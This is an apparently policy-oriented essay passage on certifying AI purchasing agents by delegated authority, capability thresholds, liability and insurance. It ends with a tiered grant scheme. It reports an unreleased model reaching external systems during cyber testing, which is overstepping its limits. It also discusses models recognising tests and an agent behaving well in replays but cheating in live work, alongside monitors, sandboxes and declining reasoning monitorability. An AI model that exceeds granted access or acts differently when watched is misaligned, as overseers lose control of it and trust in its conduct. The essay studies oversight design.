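### Autonomy is a poor measure of danger

An agent that has powerful tools but needs approval for every order can do more harm than one that runs freely but can't reach any other system. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade agents on five levels by how much control people have given up. A model that chooses which tool to use is in the middle, and one that writes and runs new code is at the top. On this scale, an agent that writes code in a sealed sandbox could rank above one that uses a payment tool. Yet one of their own examples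 of danger is an agent that could drain a bank account, and that danger comes from its access to the account.

The best reply is to base the evidence on delegated authority and severity, and to use autonomy only to judge how many errors people would still catch. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that each certification should cover a specific task, so that permission to compare products doesn't also authorise payment. The purchasing agent would need separate permissions to read drawings, request quotes and place orders.

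In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) complain that developers bury decisions about an agent's permissions in prompts and tool settings. They want a written policy that covers the agent's tiers of authority, its oversight and how people take back control. They also want a record of why the job needs an agent. Reordering gloves whenever stock falls below 50 pairs, for example, may not need any AI.

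Grading every permission separately can become unmanageable. One alternative is to grade them together by the damage the agent could do before a person or an independent control stepped in. By this measure, an agent that drafts orders but can email controlled drawings to vendors needs more evidence than one that spends £500 a month on stationery.

### A capable model may take authority nobody gave it

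Grading by authority relies on agents staying within the authority they are granted, but they can exceed it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. If a misaligned model can break out of its permissions, it may be dangerous even when it is only authorized to draft orders.

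This is why AI companies' safety frameworks rely heavily on capability thresholds. The current ones include those in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the cybersecurity threshold that OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied to a model for the first time in September 2026:

| Company | What crosses the threshold | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
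| Google | A model with enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | Periodic assessments of the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal use |
| Google (higher threshold) | A model that has substantially sped up AI progress, or could do the work of any Google team improving AI | A safety case, and approval before release or high-risk internal use |
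| Anthropic | Systems that people rely on heavily, with extensive access to sensitive assets and moderate capacity for autonomy and subterfuge | A strong argument that they won't carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely |
| OpenAI | A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step | Stronger safeguards |

Anthropic's "capability or usage" threshold in the table depends partly on how much people rely on the systems and what the systems can reach, so it is partly a rule about delegated authority. The required argument may start out simple and rest on what the models can't do, but it needs more support as the risk becomes harder to rule out. Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry. It expects to keep following the recommendation itself but doesn't guarantee that it will.

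OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed long-range autonomy as a research category, for which the company was still developing threat models and tests. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. It also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more of this evidence.

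These frameworks leave most of the judgment to the developer. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of Google's framework, describes the update as an improvement but objects that it still has "limited external accountability".

Authority levels are still needed alongside capability thresholds, because a developer can't know what each customer will let an agent spend. The two can be combined by having a model's capability set a minimum level of evidence for every agent that uses it. Suppose the purchasing agent runs on a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems. The £10,000 limit is then only as reliable as the payment system's security, and testers should attack that system with a model at least as capable. The supplier could also choose a weaker model, since an agent doesn't need to be able to find such flaws to buy gloves.

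### Should the top level stay empty?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code beyond preset limits. At the lower levels of their autonomy scale, developers control which code an agent can use and can, for example, block the agent from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes new code can create a breach that no developer foresaw.

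"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" finds no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify its risks. It cites a 1980 incident in which computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

Their evidence for a ban is fairly weak. They collected statements about agents from sources such as surveys, case studies and news articles, then reasoned about how autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. They didn't measure how often agents at different levels of autonomy cause harm. They also acknowledge that more autonomy can bring benefits such as better assistance and more relevant results. The missile case supports independent checks as much as human checks, because people needed a second warning system to discover the mistake.

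Programmers now commonly use agents that write and run code. The ban would spare many of these tools if a sandbox counts as a limit set in advance, but would otherwise outlaw a large part of current software development.

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger case when they doubt that anybody can verify such an agent. Evidence can even get weaker as models improve. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system card for the model describes a substantial decline in chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well overseers can detect problems by reading the model's reasoning. An assessor who relied on that reasoning would have weaker evidence about the more dangerous model.

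A tiered scheme can keep its top level closed until adequate proof exists, as EASA does. Mitchell and colleagues think people should always keep some control, so they would keep that level closed even with better proof. The disagreement matters little today, because adequate proof doesn't exist yet and both rules therefore forbid the same agents.

### Declaring low, and the burden on small firms

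If more authority requires more expensive evidence, firms will be tempted to declare a low level, as carmakers can, unless an assessor works out the level from the agent's permissions and order logs. *Delegation Rights* would also hold providers responsible for misleading compliance claims and for anything an agent does outside its permitted scope. The estimated loss is harder to check, because a supplier could claim that a bad order costs £2,000 when it really costs £20,000, and the agent's settings would not show the difference.

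Fixed costs fall hardest on small firms, as they did under CMMC. Suppose the assessment for grant C costs £30,000 a year. A small workshop that would save £25,000 a year in staff time by moving to grant C stays at grant B, while a competitor with twenty times as many orders pays the same fee and saves £500,000.

Sharing evidence would reduce costs, because much of what an assessor needs to know about the agent's model is the same for every customer. If the agent's developer commissions a $300,000 audit and splits the cost among 1,000 customers, each pays $300. Each customer then has to test only its own limits and buyers. Anthropic's policy similarly suggests sparing smaller AI developers from unnecessary compliance work. But a firm's size shouldn't excuse it from producing evidence about dangerous purchases, because a ten-person workshop can also supply the wrong bolt for an aircraft.

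### Alternatives to graded evidence

A standard strict enough for an agent with a £200,000 monthly budget would be far too demanding for one that drafts glove orders. A single standard would be simpler, though, and nobody could get around it by declaring a low level. A common baseline makes more sense for cheap precautions, such as complete logs and a stop control outside the agent.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its agent causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Regulators don't have to decide how much evidence is enough, because the firm has its own reason to prevent harm. This works only if the firm can pay. Suppose a supplier with £2 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a £50 million accident. The expected harm is £500,000 a year, but the supplier can't lose more than £2 million, so its expected loss is only £20,000. It would refuse to spend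 £100,000 a year on a safeguard that halved the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent £250,000 of expected harm.

One company may train the model, another build the agent and a third run it, so the law also has to decide who pays when the agent causes harm. Interface uses the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 to illustrate how a scale of autonomy could help decide this, which suggests that liability may need its own levels.

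Compulsory insurance would make it harder for firms to ignore losses they can't afford. Miles Brundage, who founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, suggests that insurers could require an audit before covering a business that depends on AI (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). One of the institute's funders is an insurer that writes AI standards and wants auditors to check compliance with them. If that insurer charged ten times as much to cover grant D as grant C, it would be running a tiered scheme with prices instead of certificates. It would still need evidence to set those prices, because past claims are little help in judging a model released last month, and one faulty model could bring claims from many customers at once.

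The most attractive alternative is to limit what an agent can reach, because those limits are easier to verify than its aims. After its model reached outside systems, OpenAI isolated riskier research work from the internet. It designed the controls so that one breach alone wouldn't give access to the internet or other internal networks. The company reported that this was very costly and delayed its research, but a spending limit on a purchasing agent should be easy to impose.

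It makes sense to restrict a purchasing agent first and then ask for evidence about the harm that restrictions can't prevent, such as ordering the wrong bolts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar sequence, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale once outsiders have the model.

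### An illustrative scheme for the purchasing agent

The following scheme is an untested illustration with invented thresholds. It covers only workshop consumables and keeps the earlier assumptions that the supplier places 10,000 orders a year, loses £2,000 on each bad one and accepts a total loss of £10,000.

The basic rule comes from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). The owner sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. Below that ceiling, the agent has only as much authority as the evidence supports, and evidence counts only while it is valid for the current system.

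Every grant requires complete logs, a stop control outside the agent and a named manager responsible for it. The payment system, not the agent, enforces the limits.

| Grant | Evidence | Who checks | Expires after | Extra reassessment triggers | What ends the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: drafts orders | Clean replay of 1,440 past orders, and 200 planted errors of which buyers catch at least 82% | A manager outside purchasing | 12 months | Buyers' workload rises by a quarter | The catch rate falls below 82%. The agent stops drafting. |
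| B: sends approved orders | The same, plus a test that no order goes out unsigned | The same manager | 12 months | The approval software changes | An unsigned order goes out, and the agent returns to A. A low catch rate stops it completely. |
| C: sends orders up to £10,000 | Clean replay of 3,000 orders, a week of attacks by hired testers, and planted orders showing that people cancel at least half of the bad ones in time | An outside assessor | 6 months | The agent starts working with other agents | The agent breaks a limit, or bad orders cost over £5,000 in a quarter. It returns to B. |
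| D: spends a monthly budget | The same as C, but with a monitor that catches at least half of the planted errors, controls that hold each loss to £2,000, and an outside review of the model's alignment | The outside assessor, plus reviewers with access to the model's internals | 3 months | The monitor changes, or the developer reports new misbehaviour | The agent breaks a limit or the monitor fails. It returns to B. |

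The 1,440 orders come from the earlier formula, cautiously assuming that buyers miss 24% of bad orders. Grants A and B need almost the same evidence because both depend on a buyer's check. Grant D requires more kinds of evidence than C, but no more test orders.

A new model, new instructions, a new tool, a new type of goods or a wider permission triggers reassessment of any grant. Each change voids only the evidence it affects. For example, a new model voids the replay and the attack tests, but not a test of the payment limits, unless the model is much better at hacking than the old one. The supplier can keep the old model running until the new one passes. If a buyer tries to raise the automatic-approval threshold from £500 to £5,000, the payment system blocks the change until the supplier has evidence for grant C.

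Some kinds of authority are never granted, however strong the evidence. The agent may never change its own limits, send controlled drawings without approval, or buy flight-critical parts that nobody will inspect.

There are precedents for most of this. *Soei* would demote a coding agent automatically if a model upgrade made its results worse. At least every six months, OpenAI reconsiders whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and it must revise them if new integrations increase the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI has also withdrawn and restored authority in practice. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts how limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and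 later redeployed the model with new safeguards.

The reviewers for grant D could resemble those described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI brings in Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce under rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The supplier couldn't commission such a review itself, so it would have to choose a model whose developer already has one.

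### Would it avoid the earlier failures?

| Earlier failure | What the scheme does about it | Does the problem remain? |
|---|---|---|
| CMMC contractors overrated themselves | Uses planted errors, and outside assessors for C and D | Yes, at A and B |
| CMMC had too few assessors | Requires outsiders only for C and D | Probably |
| Small firms paid the most for their size | Lets customers share evidence about the model | Partly |
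| Certificates went out of date | Voids evidence when something relevant changes | Only if a change goes unnoticed |
| Boeing gave MCAS more authority but kept its rating | Blocks wider permissions until new evidence exists | Mostly fixed |
| Carmakers could declare a low level | Works out the grant from settings and logs | Firms could still understate losses |
| Buyers mistook a Common Criteria level for security | Names the goods, limits and grant in each certificate | Partly, since "grade D" would still sound impressive |
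| Models recognised tests | Reviews the model's internals for D and limits losses | Yes |

Suppose 10,000 firms wanted grant C, and each needed two five-day assessments a year. That would take 100,000 working days a year, or about 450 full-time assessors. CMMC had more than twice that many assessors by August 2026, but testing AI agents takes rarer skills, and Kahn notes that AI companies often hire away the few people who have them. More frequent assessments for grant D, and repeat assessments after every model change, would require even more assessors.

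Cost is also a problem. At two minutes per order, checking 3,000 replayed orders takes 100 hours. If the supplier pays its checkers £30 an hour and repeats the check after each of four model changes a year, it spends £12,000 a year, more than the £10,000 loss it was willing to accept. It could save money by checking only the orders where the agent and the original buyer disagreed, but it would then miss any mistakes they shared. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* sensibly proposes judging such schemes by their cost, how often they give false assurance and how long reassessment takes after a change.

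A powerful customer could still drop the scheme, as the Pentagon did with outside assessment. An agent could also behave well in the replay because it notices that the orders are a year old. If it then misbehaved in live work, the supplier would depend on the payment limits to contain the losses. Those limits could hold an agent under grant D to its monthly budget, but the supplier wouldn't learn from them that the agent had been cheating.
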